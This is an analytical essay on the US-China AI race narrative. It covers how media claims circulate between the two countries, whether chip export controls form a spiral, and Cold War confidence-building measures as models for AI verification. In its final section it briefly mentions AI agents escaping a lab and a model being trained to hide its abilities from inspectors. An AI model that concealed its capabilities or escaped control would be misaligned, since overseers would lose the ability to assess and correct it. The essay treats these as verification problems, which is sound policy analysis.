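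In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was AI's Sputnik moment. Within days, according to Liu and Widder, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" and presented it as a wake-up call. Xinhua celebrated R1 as a model that had come out of nowhere and put China in the lead.

AlphaGo, a program from a British company that Google owned, won at Go, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a strong model that was cheap to train. Neither was a government project, whereas the Soviet state launched Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry nuclear weapons. Comparing them to Sputnik therefore makes a company's achievement look like a state's. The comparison also suggests a response, because Americans remember Sputnik for the space program that followed. The phrase traveled between the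 two countries, but Schumer did not cite Chinese alarm about AlphaGo as evidence of a threat, so this was not a full loop in which each side cited the other's alarm.

### How the CNAS report became a plan to bomb data centers

On August 27, 2026, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The study concluded that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but "is not the North Star" for China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley. Its nine recommendations included preparing to steal the technology and setting up diplomatic channels with China, with AGI on the agenda.

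On September 3, Stokes told an online audience that American agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. The South China Morning Post reported the study and the event from Hong Kong. The next morning Guancha summarized the Post's article for mainland readers, and China.com carried the same text in its military section. Guancha said the study's options included military strikes on Chinese data centers, even before China had AGI.

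The story soon returned to the United States, and its wording grew harsher as it spread. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), in the American magazine Futurism, relied partly on the Post. An international database of AI incidents added an AI-generated entry, the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). A week later, the technology site TechRadar published Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026).

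| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| August 27 | CNAS, list of recommendations | Hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene |
| September 4 | Guancha, headline | A think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centers |
| September 4 | Wilkins, headline | It is time to consider military strikes |
| September 4 | OECD, title | A think tank proposes military strikes |
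| September 11 | Collins, headline | Bomb Chinese data centers |

Other details changed too. Wilkins wrote that the study assumed AGI was inevitable, but CNAS had declined to judge whether or when AGI would emerge and asked what would follow if it did. Guancha left out the "North Star" finding, which would have shown Chinese readers that a hawkish American study expressed doubt that China was set on AGI. The database entry described the recommendation as "widely criticized as reckless", but the accusation of recklessness in Guancha's headline came from an American, and the only critic Guancha named was William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington.

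The only observation about the United States in all this coverage is that an analyst at an influential think tank wants Washington to plan for such strikes. That observation is accurate and useful to Beijing, and Guancha also told its readers that a think-tank report is not government policy. The coverage contains no new observation about Chinese AGI. The reasoning will become circular if American analysts start to cite Chinese anger over the study as a sign of hostile intent, or if they treat a new Chinese secrecy rule as proof of a hidden program when China adopted it for fear of being bombed.

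### Who promotes the language of a race

The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes many such appeals, drawing on an April 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. The study, *When the Chips Are Down*, examines technology companies and investors as "power brokers" in the US-China race. It traces the race language to 2017 and shows how companies have used it to seek military contracts, chip controls and lighter regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024, a website funded by Marc Andreessen's firm told Californians that a safety-testing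 bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The companies made similar arguments when the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including faster data center construction and looser copyright rules for training data. According to Paul Triolo's essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, Anthropic's March 2025 submission stressed the need for strict controls on chip exports to countries such as China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called such controls misguided and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Some of these companies probably chose the argument to suit the policy they wanted, although people can also sincerely disagree about how to win a race.

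One early claim had especially little evidence behind it. Transformer relays a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a congressional commission called for an American Manhattan Project for AGI, and in 2025 Li and Yang described Stargate as if it were one. No known document shows that the commission relied on Altman's claim, so this apparent loop fails the second step of the test. Li and Yang's article does seem to depend on the commission's proposals.

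### Interested parties can be right

A company that profits from fear of China may still be correct about China. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race story are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Hannas and Chang at CSET, who don't sell chips or models, also think China is pursuing AGI, as does the Jamestown Foundation.

A speaker's motive mainly affects how strong a statement is as evidence. If an AI company would warn of a Chinese race whether or not one existed, its warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should neither raise nor lower the odds that the race exists. Reassuring statements need the same scrutiny, because a remark that seems to go against a company's interest can also serve it. In May 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic said that people had overhyped DeepSeek and that it was not a threat, but he added that it might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited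 computing power, which supported Anthropic's case for chip controls.

Critics of race language have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which the article lists among the groups that shaped Washington's thinking about China. Triolo, who calls the race a "self-fulfilling prophecy", advises companies on Chinese technology.

The critics also cite one another and share authors. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and co-wrote both an article in The Wire China and the 2026 study. One of that study's co-authors wrote the Transformer article. Rendall and colleagues cite the study and Triolo's essay for their claim that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. Counting these as five or six independent findings would be the same mistake as counting the headlines about bombing.

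The belief that a lead in AI would be decisive rests on even fewer sources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* collects statements of the view that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, and at least nine of its footnotes cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays. Those essays contain arguments and forecasts, which may be good, but nobody has yet observed such a lead.

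### What breaks a loop

New observations can break a loop of claims that cite each other, provided they are independent of the people making the claims. American satellites ended the missile scare in 1961, after Soviet boasts and American commentary had fed it for years. CAISI does something similar when it runs a Chinese model on its own machines, though its tests measure ability, not intentions. Evidence about computing power is a better guide to intentions. Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize the country's computing power, which a serious state drive for AGI would probably require.

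Such observations are scarce, as Hannas and colleagues have long complained. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* warned that agreements based on trust are "sterile" without open access to scientific literature. If either country closes its journals and models to foreigners, its rival will have to rely more on commentary.

More coverage of an AI race does not help establish that there is one. Beall (2025) told the House committee on China that he was grateful for the countless headlines about the race, because they showed that Americans had at least partly woken up. But headlines reflect what editors think readers care about, and a false alarm can produce as many as a real one. Official denials are equally weak evidence, because they are only signals. Skeptics can expose a bad citation, but they add no observations unless they have gone back to the evidence.

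### Does translation spread alarm?

Sometimes an accurate translation spreads alarm because the original is alarming. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails (Transformer). This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes a real harm caused by the language, which a better translation would not have reduced.

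Scholars at Fudan University used translation differently. In March 2026 the university's center for AI governance published a Chinese version of a RAND report on AGI strategy. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) introduced the report as an argument for preserving humanity's ability to direct its own future. The editors were most struck by a limited basis for cooperation between rivals, quoting RAND's view that both countries want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". Earlier that year the same center had described the Genesis Mission as a "nationwide mobilization", so its scholars were not simply well disposed toward American programs.

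The editors were selective too. RAND's title refers to a debate between people who want to develop AI fast and people who see it as an existential threat, and the editors drew attention to common ground between the two countries. They also acknowledged making edits to meet the publication standards of think-tank research. An American who reads only their introduction could overestimate Chinese interest in cooperation, just as a Chinese reader of Guancha could overestimate American interest in bombing. But unlike a news summary, a translation of a whole report lets readers find the passages that an editor passed over.

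## Are the reactions really reactions?

The two governments also act on their suspicions. Since 2022 each has restricted what the other can buy, and news reports often describe a new restriction or research program as a response to the rival's last one. A series of such responses would look like a spiral, but a government can also act soon after its rival for largely unrelated reasons.

### What a spiral predicts

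If the record shows a spiral, we would expect each government's moves to follow the other's, and officials to justify them by pointing to the other government. We would also expect the moves to go further than profit or domestic politics would explain, and to ease when the governments fear each other less.

The first two predictions are weak tests. Officials may cite a rival to win support for something they already wanted, and governments act often enough that some moves will closely follow a rival's by chance. If a government takes 12 notable steps on AI or chips a year, at random times, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will come within 30 days after any given move by its rival.

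Three other explanations fit some of the same events but differ on what triggers a move and what happens when the rival eases off.

| Explanation | What triggers a move | What happens when the rival eases off |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral | A step by the rival that looks threatening | The government eases off too, perhaps after a delay |
| Competition among companies | A competitor's product or customers' demand, in any country | Companies keep spending |
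| Pursuit of advantage | A chance to gain or keep a lead | The government keeps up the pressure |
| Domestic politics | An election, a scandal or lobbying | It depends on voters and lobbyists |

Retaliation can also look like a spiral. A government that retaliates to make its rival withdraw a measure is bargaining, and isn't necessarily acting out of fear. Bargaining moves are usually public, and two governments can agree to withdraw them in one deal without trusting each other more than before.

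### The chip controls, step by step

| Date | Step | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | The US restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Keep them out of weapons programs, military planning and surveillance |
| October 17, 2023 | The US adds slower chips, and sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Stop buyers from getting around the first rule |
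| January 13, 2025 | The US announces worldwide licensing for AI chips (the AI Diffusion Rule) | Keep advanced AI from malicious actors |
| May 2025 to January 2026 | The US drops that rule and allows some sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China | Help American companies and keep buyers on American technology |
| October 16, 2026 | China drafts export controls on 23 AI technologies | Prevent misuse and protect national security |
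| November 19, 2026 | The US requires licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely | Stop Chinese companies from using abroad what they cannot import |

The October 2022 rule is hard to connect to any one Chinese move. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He contrasted this with the earlier policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. That sounds like the pursuit of advantage, though a government that feared an aggressive rival would also want a large lead. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony.

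The 2023 extension was mainly a response to companies. Nvidia had designed slower chips that fell just below the limits, and Chinese firms could buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. The American law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted press reports that officials expected to update the controls at least once a year. Plans to tighten the rules every year do not depend on China doing something alarming first.

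The Biden administration announced the Diffusion Rule a week before it left office, so its approaching departure explains the timing better than anything China did. China's commerce ministry objected the same day. The ministry said the rule would hurt companies worldwide, including American ones (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*, 2025).

### China's own chips

Beijing's chip program is older than the American controls. The state's main semiconductor fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first. The same growth would have brought the third to about 300 billion yuan, so the actual round was about 15 percent above the trend.

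This comparison probably understates the American influence, because the trend itself includes a reaction to American restrictions. Washington had cut the telecom company ZTE off from American parts in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, just before the second round. But rising demand for chips would have given Beijing a reason to spend more anyway.

The controls also nearly coincided with a commercial shock. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first rule. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China and how the country's developers could compete. Attributing the growth of Chinese AI after 2022 to the controls requires separating their effect from ChatGPT's. This is nearly impossible for AI models but easier for chips, because ChatGPT made Chinese companies want more chips without giving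 them a reason to prefer Huawei's to Nvidia's.

### Retaliation and truce

The clearest example of one side reacting to the other came in the fall of 2025. On September 29, the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least 50 percent owned by firms already on it (Cui, *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*). Ten days later, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, batteries and other materials. A Chinese spokesman presented them as a response to the American rule and to the risk of diversion (Mayer Brown, *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials*, 2025).

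Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces the rare-earth rule to regulations that China had already published in October 2024. Those regulations imitated American rules covering foreign products that contain American technology. Under the new rule, foreign goods could need a Chinese license if certain Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The Polish think tank OSW (2025) observed that the controls applied worldwide and would make it harder for other countries to build their own supply chains. Even if the American rule explains when China acted, a response aimed only at Washington would not have needed global controls, so their design also partly reflects a pursuit of advantage.

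In November 2025 the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China paused its new controls. The law firm Pillsbury noted that China's legal framework remained in place and advised companies to prepare for the controls to return. This looks more like bargaining than a drop in fear, because both governments traded away measures they could later restore.

A similar exchange followed the Pentagon's listing of Alibaba and others as Chinese military companies on June 8, 2026. Two weeks later, China restricted exports to 10 American entities and took procurement measures against 46 companies. The Chinese commerce ministry called both steps a response to the list (MOFCOM 2026). These episodes fit the first two predictions of the spiral model, but neither involved an effort to build more powerful AI.

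### What happened when Washington eased off

The American relaxations are a better test. In a spiral, Washington should ease its controls because it has become less afraid of China. But DeepSeek made American officials more afraid in January 2025, and four months later the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The announcement came amid protests from industry and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

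The H20 chip shows the same pattern. Fear of DeepSeek could explain why Washington blocked its sale to China in April 2025, but Washington reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

In January 2026 Washington began reviewing H200 sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists conditions including testing in the United States and proof that American buyers had enough chips. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data center contractor Introl, also lists a 25 percent tariff and a cap on volume.

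Beijing did not reciprocate, and it limited Chinese companies' purchases of both chips. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by Lutnick in spring 2026 suggesting that Nvidia had sold no H200s in China. Chinese officials may still have been afraid, since Washington had blocked the H20, released it within three months, and could easily reverse itself again. But they also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. The spiral model can explain their behavior only if we assume that reversible concessions don't reduce fear, which is plausible but makes the model hard to disprove.

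### China's draft of October 2026

China's draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict another 26. Only 23 of the 40 involve AI; the rest involve solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported the ministry's statement that the revision was routine and targeted no country. It also quoted Cui as saying the list would keep China's best technology from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners.

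American observers saw a threat to the trade truce. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reported that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that Washington might soon retaliate.

The evidence suggests that the draft's origins predate any American move that autumn. Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the best models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, traces much of the policy to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the sale in April 2026. The draft would give them a standing rule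 for such cases.

The draft restricts a large model if it meets any one of several conditions, such as training with at least 10^26 operations, having at least two trillion parameters or ranking in the world's top ten. It exempts technology that a company has already released openly. The Diffusion Rule used the same 10^26 threshold and also exempted open models, so Beijing seems to have borrowed from an American control that Washington had stopped enforcing. Borrowing a rival's legal technique is a kind of reaction, but a country can do it without fearing the rival's AI.

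The draft's ban on exporting AI that can generate and modify malicious code shows some sign of fear. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. This is one of the better examples of a spiral in the record, although a company that sells security software would want such a model for commercial reasons too.

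The draft has so far been mild in practice. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by October 22, six days after the draft came out, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Rong also describes the controls as a bargaining chip for talks on AI governance.

### The American rule of November 2026

The American rule on remote use had a long history before China published its draft, although it took effect 34 days afterward and so seemed to confirm Cutler's warning. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to close the remote-use gap, and had passed an earlier version of the bill in 2024. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had issued guidance that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licenses (BIS 2026).

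The immediate cause of the rule was probably political. The government filed it on November 16, four days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned during the Megaspeed scandal. Morrison Foerster noted the attention to smuggling and the likelihood of tough questions from Congress. Unusually, the announcement (BIS, 2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The announcement mentioned circumvention through third countries but not China's export controls.

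The rule applies to any data center, or group of linked ones, that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200 chips. A large American training cluster has about 100,000 chips, so the rule will cover much ordinary commercial work as well as any attempt to train a leading model. It also took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when the spiral model predicts restraint.

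China's commerce ministry had already objected to another American restriction in October, when Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. It called the order an overstretching of national security (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

The spiral account explains a substantial part of China's drive for its own chips. It only partly explains the retaliation of 2025 and 2026, which bargaining explains at least as well, and it explains little about when Washington tightened or relaxed its chip rules.

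### Did the controls meet a danger or create one?

The case for the controls begins with China's weapons programs. In 2021 Washington blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing organizations that it said were helping to modernize the military. Two years later The Wall Street Journal found that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had bought American chips at least a dozen times since 2020, although it had been on the blacklist since 1997. Chips used to train chatbots can also be used to simulate warheads, and an exporter can't control who uses them after delivery. If China would arm itself whatever Washington did, selling it the chips would only help it do so.

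Even a critic like Graylin accepts that the controls have slowed Chinese chipmakers in the short run, that they could buy time in a war, and that officials may have intelligence the public has not seen.

In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo objects that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no links to the army. He also finds no evidence that military-linked companies would put sensitive work on foreign cloud services, which he says no government would allow. His objection weakens the military case for the rule on remote use but does not remove it, because a civilian company could train a model abroad and bring it home, where the army could run it in secret.

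Triolo and Graylin both argue that the controls helped create the competitor they were meant to hold back. Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips, so Chinese chipmakers had trouble finding customers who would pay for several generations of inferior products. Once Washington blocked the better chips, those companies had to buy Chinese ones. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was more cautious, telling Guancha that foreign pressure can force progress but that the effect is "not automatic". Cai expects costs to rise first and substitutes to follow, with a leap in ability only if China also improves its basic research and its use of AI in industry.

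The controls could have both kept chips from weapons designers and given Huawei a market. But the evidence that they created a rival effort is much stronger for chips than for AGI. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had assembled about 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips in 2021, before the first controls.

### A research network that was years in the making

On December 23, 2025, China launched an AI agent that scientists can use to plan research, run simulations on the country's supercomputers and write reports. President Trump had announced the Genesis Mission 29 days earlier. *China launches super-powered AI science system*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted in The Star, said in its headline that the system would "take on" Genesis.

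The same article contains most of the evidence against that reading. China had started the underlying supercomputing network in 2023 and opened its platform in Tianjin in April 2024. When the agent launched, the network linked more than 30 computing centers and had over a thousand institutional users. The agent supported nearly 100 scientific workflows, which a team could hardly have built and tested in a month. The officials quoted at the launch talked about giving scientists better tools and did not mention the United States.

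The article also describes Genesis as Washington's "answer" to the AI+ plan that China issued in August, so a reader could conclude that each country was copying the other. Neither claim is well supported, because the US Energy Department had proposed a similar program, called FASST, in 2024, and scientists in both countries had been using AI for years.

The spiral account explains almost nothing about why China built the network. Officials may have timed or publicized the launch with Genesis in mind, but nobody has published evidence of that. The first stage was not part of a spiral, but later stages could be if Beijing now expands the network faster than its scientists' demand would justify and cites Genesis as the reason.

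### Whom the companies are racing

Most American spending on AI comes from companies whose closest competitors are also American. In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. They feared losing search traffic to another Bay Area company.

DeepSeek's R1, released on January 20, 2025, allows a rough test of whether a Chinese success changes what these companies spend. Investors briefly expected its cheap methods to reduce the need for chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft had announced plans to spend $80 billion on AI data centers before R1 appeared, and Meta, Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases in the weeks afterward. But their spending had already risen sharply in 2024, and executives told investors that customers wanted more computing power than the companies could supply, so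 the timing alone doesn't show that they were reacting to R1.

The size of the American effort is also hard to explain by Chinese competition. Cai cites Stanford University figures showing that US private AI investment was about 23 times China's in 2025. As Cai notes, the ratio leaves out Chinese state funds, so it exaggerates the gap. But a company that mainly feared Chinese rivals would have little reason to spend most of its effort outbidding American ones for customers, engineers and electricity.

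Graylin describes similar competition in China. ByteDance competes for Chinese consumers with its chatbot, Zhipu earns most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, and MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue abroad. The release of open models also has commercial explanations, although Americans sometimes take it for a national strategy. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. Graylin adds that the state can still overrule these companies.

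Fear of China probably influences American policy more than it influences company budgets. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) describes the big American cloud companies as a lobby that encourages the administration to believe in a single race to superintelligence. The fear has also been used in a local dispute over a data center in Utah, where someone linked the project's opponents to China. It was later conceded that there was no evidence for the accusation.

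The spiral account therefore explains very little of the private spending, but it helps explain why Washington has made the buildout easier. If customers stopped paying for new data centers and Washington covered the losses to stay ahead of China, competition among companies would no longer fully explain the spending.

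## Confidence-building measures, from the Cold War to the 2026 AI incident channel

Fear is only one reason for what Washington and Beijing have done, but it is the one that better information could reduce. A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as notification or inspection, that makes a state's intentions easier to judge without limiting its forces. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several such measures between 1963 and 1988 while both kept arming. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and commentators immediately compared it with the hotline, the first of the Cold War measures.

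### The Cold War record

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. To save time, Soviet officials read later messages out on the radio. The next year, the two governments set up a hotline that used teleprinters rather than telephones. Each side wrote in its own language, and translators at the other end had time to get the words right.

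The Washington-Moscow hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward it. Soviet crews watching the carriers could have concluded that the United States was entering the war, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why. But leaders could also lie on the hotline. When President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops, who had just killed its president.

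The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 changed how American and Soviet crews behaved. They had been aiming guns at each other and maneuvering at close range, and in 1967 an American destroyer scraped against Soviet warships on consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep a safe distance from ships they shadowed, signal their movements and stop simulating attacks. Aimed guns then became a better warning sign, because crews no longer aimed them just to annoy each other. Officers from the two navies also met privately every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became much less common, but the agreement could not settle legal disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that the Americans had a right to be there.

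In the arms treaties of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, which the treaties called "national technical means of verification", or deliberately hide weapons from them. President Johnson had told an audience in 1967 that satellites showed American guesses about Soviet missiles to be far too high, and that "we were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor". Satellites could also expose cheating. In 1983 they found a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and six years later the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

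Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 governments agreed to give 21 days' notice of maneuvers with more than 25,000 troops. Analysts who knew the dates could expect the troop trains and radio traffic, and had more reason to worry if they appeared unannounced. But the rules were weak. In 1981, during a political crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union held a huge exercise nearby and left the number of troops out of its notice. Able Archer 83, the exercise that alarmed some officers working on Operation RYAN, was mainly for headquarters staff and moved too few troops to require notice.

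The Stockholm agreement of 1986 lowered the threshold for announcing military exercises to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and lengthened the notice to 42 days. It also let governments demand inspections that the host could not refuse, up to three a year. American officers carried out their first inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

A 1988 agreement required Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches and to specify the launch and target areas. Such a notice is useless if it doesn't reach the people watching the radar. Norway told Russia about a research rocket weeks before launching it in January 1995, but the notice never reached the radar crews. They thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and their alert reached President Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase that linked him to the nuclear forces.

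The United States and China have had more trouble reaching each other by phone in a crisis than Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to get anyone in Beijing to answer. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the Pentagon. Advance notice of missile launches has gone somewhat better. In September 2024, China told Washington beforehand about a long-range missile test over the Pacific.

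### What would have to change for AI

| Cold War measure | Why it worked | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Leaders knew, or could quickly find out, what their own forces were doing | The facts are in a company's records, and the company may need days to understand them |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Both navies recognized a dangerous maneuver | Nobody has agreed which acts by AI agents are dangerous, and victims may not know whose agents they are |
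| Pledge on satellites | Missile silos and large radars are easy to see and have few other uses | Satellites can find a data center but cannot show what it is training |
| Notice of exercises | Exercises have dates, places and troops that observers can count | Companies start, stop and restart training for their own reasons |
| Notice of missile launches | The other side's radar would probably catch an unannounced launch | Outsiders cannot see a training run begin |

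Private ownership may be the hardest of these problems, because a government can pass on only what its companies tell it. A California law signed in 2025 generally gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The 15-day limit is far too long for a crisis channel. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators a few hours at most to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but these concern hacking and would not clearly apply to a developer whose model had escaped.

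### The tension between transparency and security

When a government shares information to reassure a rival, it may also help the rival attack it or copy its technology. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but showing them that much may make a government easier to defeat.

In Iraq in the 1990s, for example, American intelligence officers used United Nations weapons inspections as cover for spying on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraqi officials therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when they had no weapons to hide, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

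The tension is worse for AI. An inspector with access to a trained model might be able to copy it, whereas an inspector counting warheads cannot take one away. A few sentences about a training method could also save a rival months of work. Even an honest account of how a lab's agents escaped would have to describe what they can do and which software flaw they used, and other companies might not have fixed that flaw yet.

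The leader and the follower also fear different things. American labs mostly worry about theft. Chinese strategists have long argued that a country with few nuclear weapons needs to keep them secret, because a stronger enemy could destroy them if it knew where they were. A government that is behind in AI might similarly prefer that its rival not know how far behind it is.

Negotiators can ease the tension by designing an inspection to establish a single fact. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked much like it from the outside. American inspectors at the Votkinsk factory, which made the permitted missile, could X-ray part of a missile as it left the plant. The image was supposed to distinguish the two types without revealing the design.

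### Five measures for AI

Researchers and officials have proposed several AI versions of the Cold War measures.

| Measure | What it would reveal | How a government or company could cheat | Misreading it could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | The owner, date and rough size of a run | Split the run up, or describe it as ordinary customer service | Taking a commercial model for a crash program |
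| Shared test methods | How each side looks for dangerous abilities, and which ones worry it | Agree on tests and not run them, or train a model to hide what it can do | Taking an unfamiliar safety standard for carelessness |
| Incident reports | That a lab lost control of a system, and partly how | Stay silent, or report an attack as an accident | Taking an accident for an attack |
| Agreed terms | Very little | Keep a word vague on purpose | Taking plans for general-purpose AI for plans to build AGI |
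| Outside inspection of compute | How many chips a site has and what kind of work they do | Keep chips at a site that inspectors don't know about | Taking a busy data center for a secret project |

A notice of a training run is only a signal, but if notices were routine, a missing one would be more informative. Suppose 5 percent of the very large runs in a country belong to a crash program. Companies announce 95 percent of the ordinary runs, and the crash program announces 30 percent of its own to avoid suspicion. If a rival's analysts find a large run that was announced, they should lower the probability that it belongs to a crash program from 5 to about 1.6 percent. If it wasn't announced, they should raise the probability to about 42 percent. But more than half of the unannounced runs would still be ordinary ones whose owners forgot or didn't bother to announce them, so analysts should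 ask about a missing notice before raising an alarm.

Both governments have used a threshold of 10^26 training operations in export controls, and they could also use it to determine which training runs require a notice. They would need to revise it regularly, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a strong model.

Inspection would be harder to cheat. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips in large data centers occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are working on. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the fingerprints match a training run the company has declared. They could do this on computers inside the data center, so the model would not have to leave the building. If 2 percent of the chips were secretly doing other work, a random sample of 100 would have an 87 percent chance of including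 at least one of them, and a sample of 200 would have a 98 percent chance.

These percentages apply only to chips that inspectors know about. American officials have trouble tracing chips smuggled into China, so they would have reason to doubt any Chinese declaration. Beijing would also need assurances about data centers that the Pentagon rents or builds.

Test methods are easier to share if negotiators choose the subject carefully. A test of whether an agent obeys an order to stop contains far fewer clues about how to write a working cyberattack than a test of whether a model can write one. It also concerns the loss of control that officials in both countries say they fear. Brookings' Kyle Chan suggested starting with limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, but warned that distrust could slow even that exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks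 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Agreeing on terminology would be the least demanding measure, since neither government would have to give the other access to a building or disclose a result. A joint glossary of English and Chinese terms would also help clarify the ambiguous term 通用人工智能. The diplomacy of 2026 has made such a glossary more necessary.

### From Geneva to Washington

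Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement addressed the fear that a rival might let a machine launch its missiles before anyone could correct a false alarm. But neither leader offered a way to check the promise, and a government could break it without outsiders noticing.

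Talks on AI resumed as part of trade diplomacy. In September 2026 the two countries' economic teams held a dialogue on AI, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to China's commerce ministry. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) called it the countries' first, but it was the first only within the trade talks. Bessent focused on creating an incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

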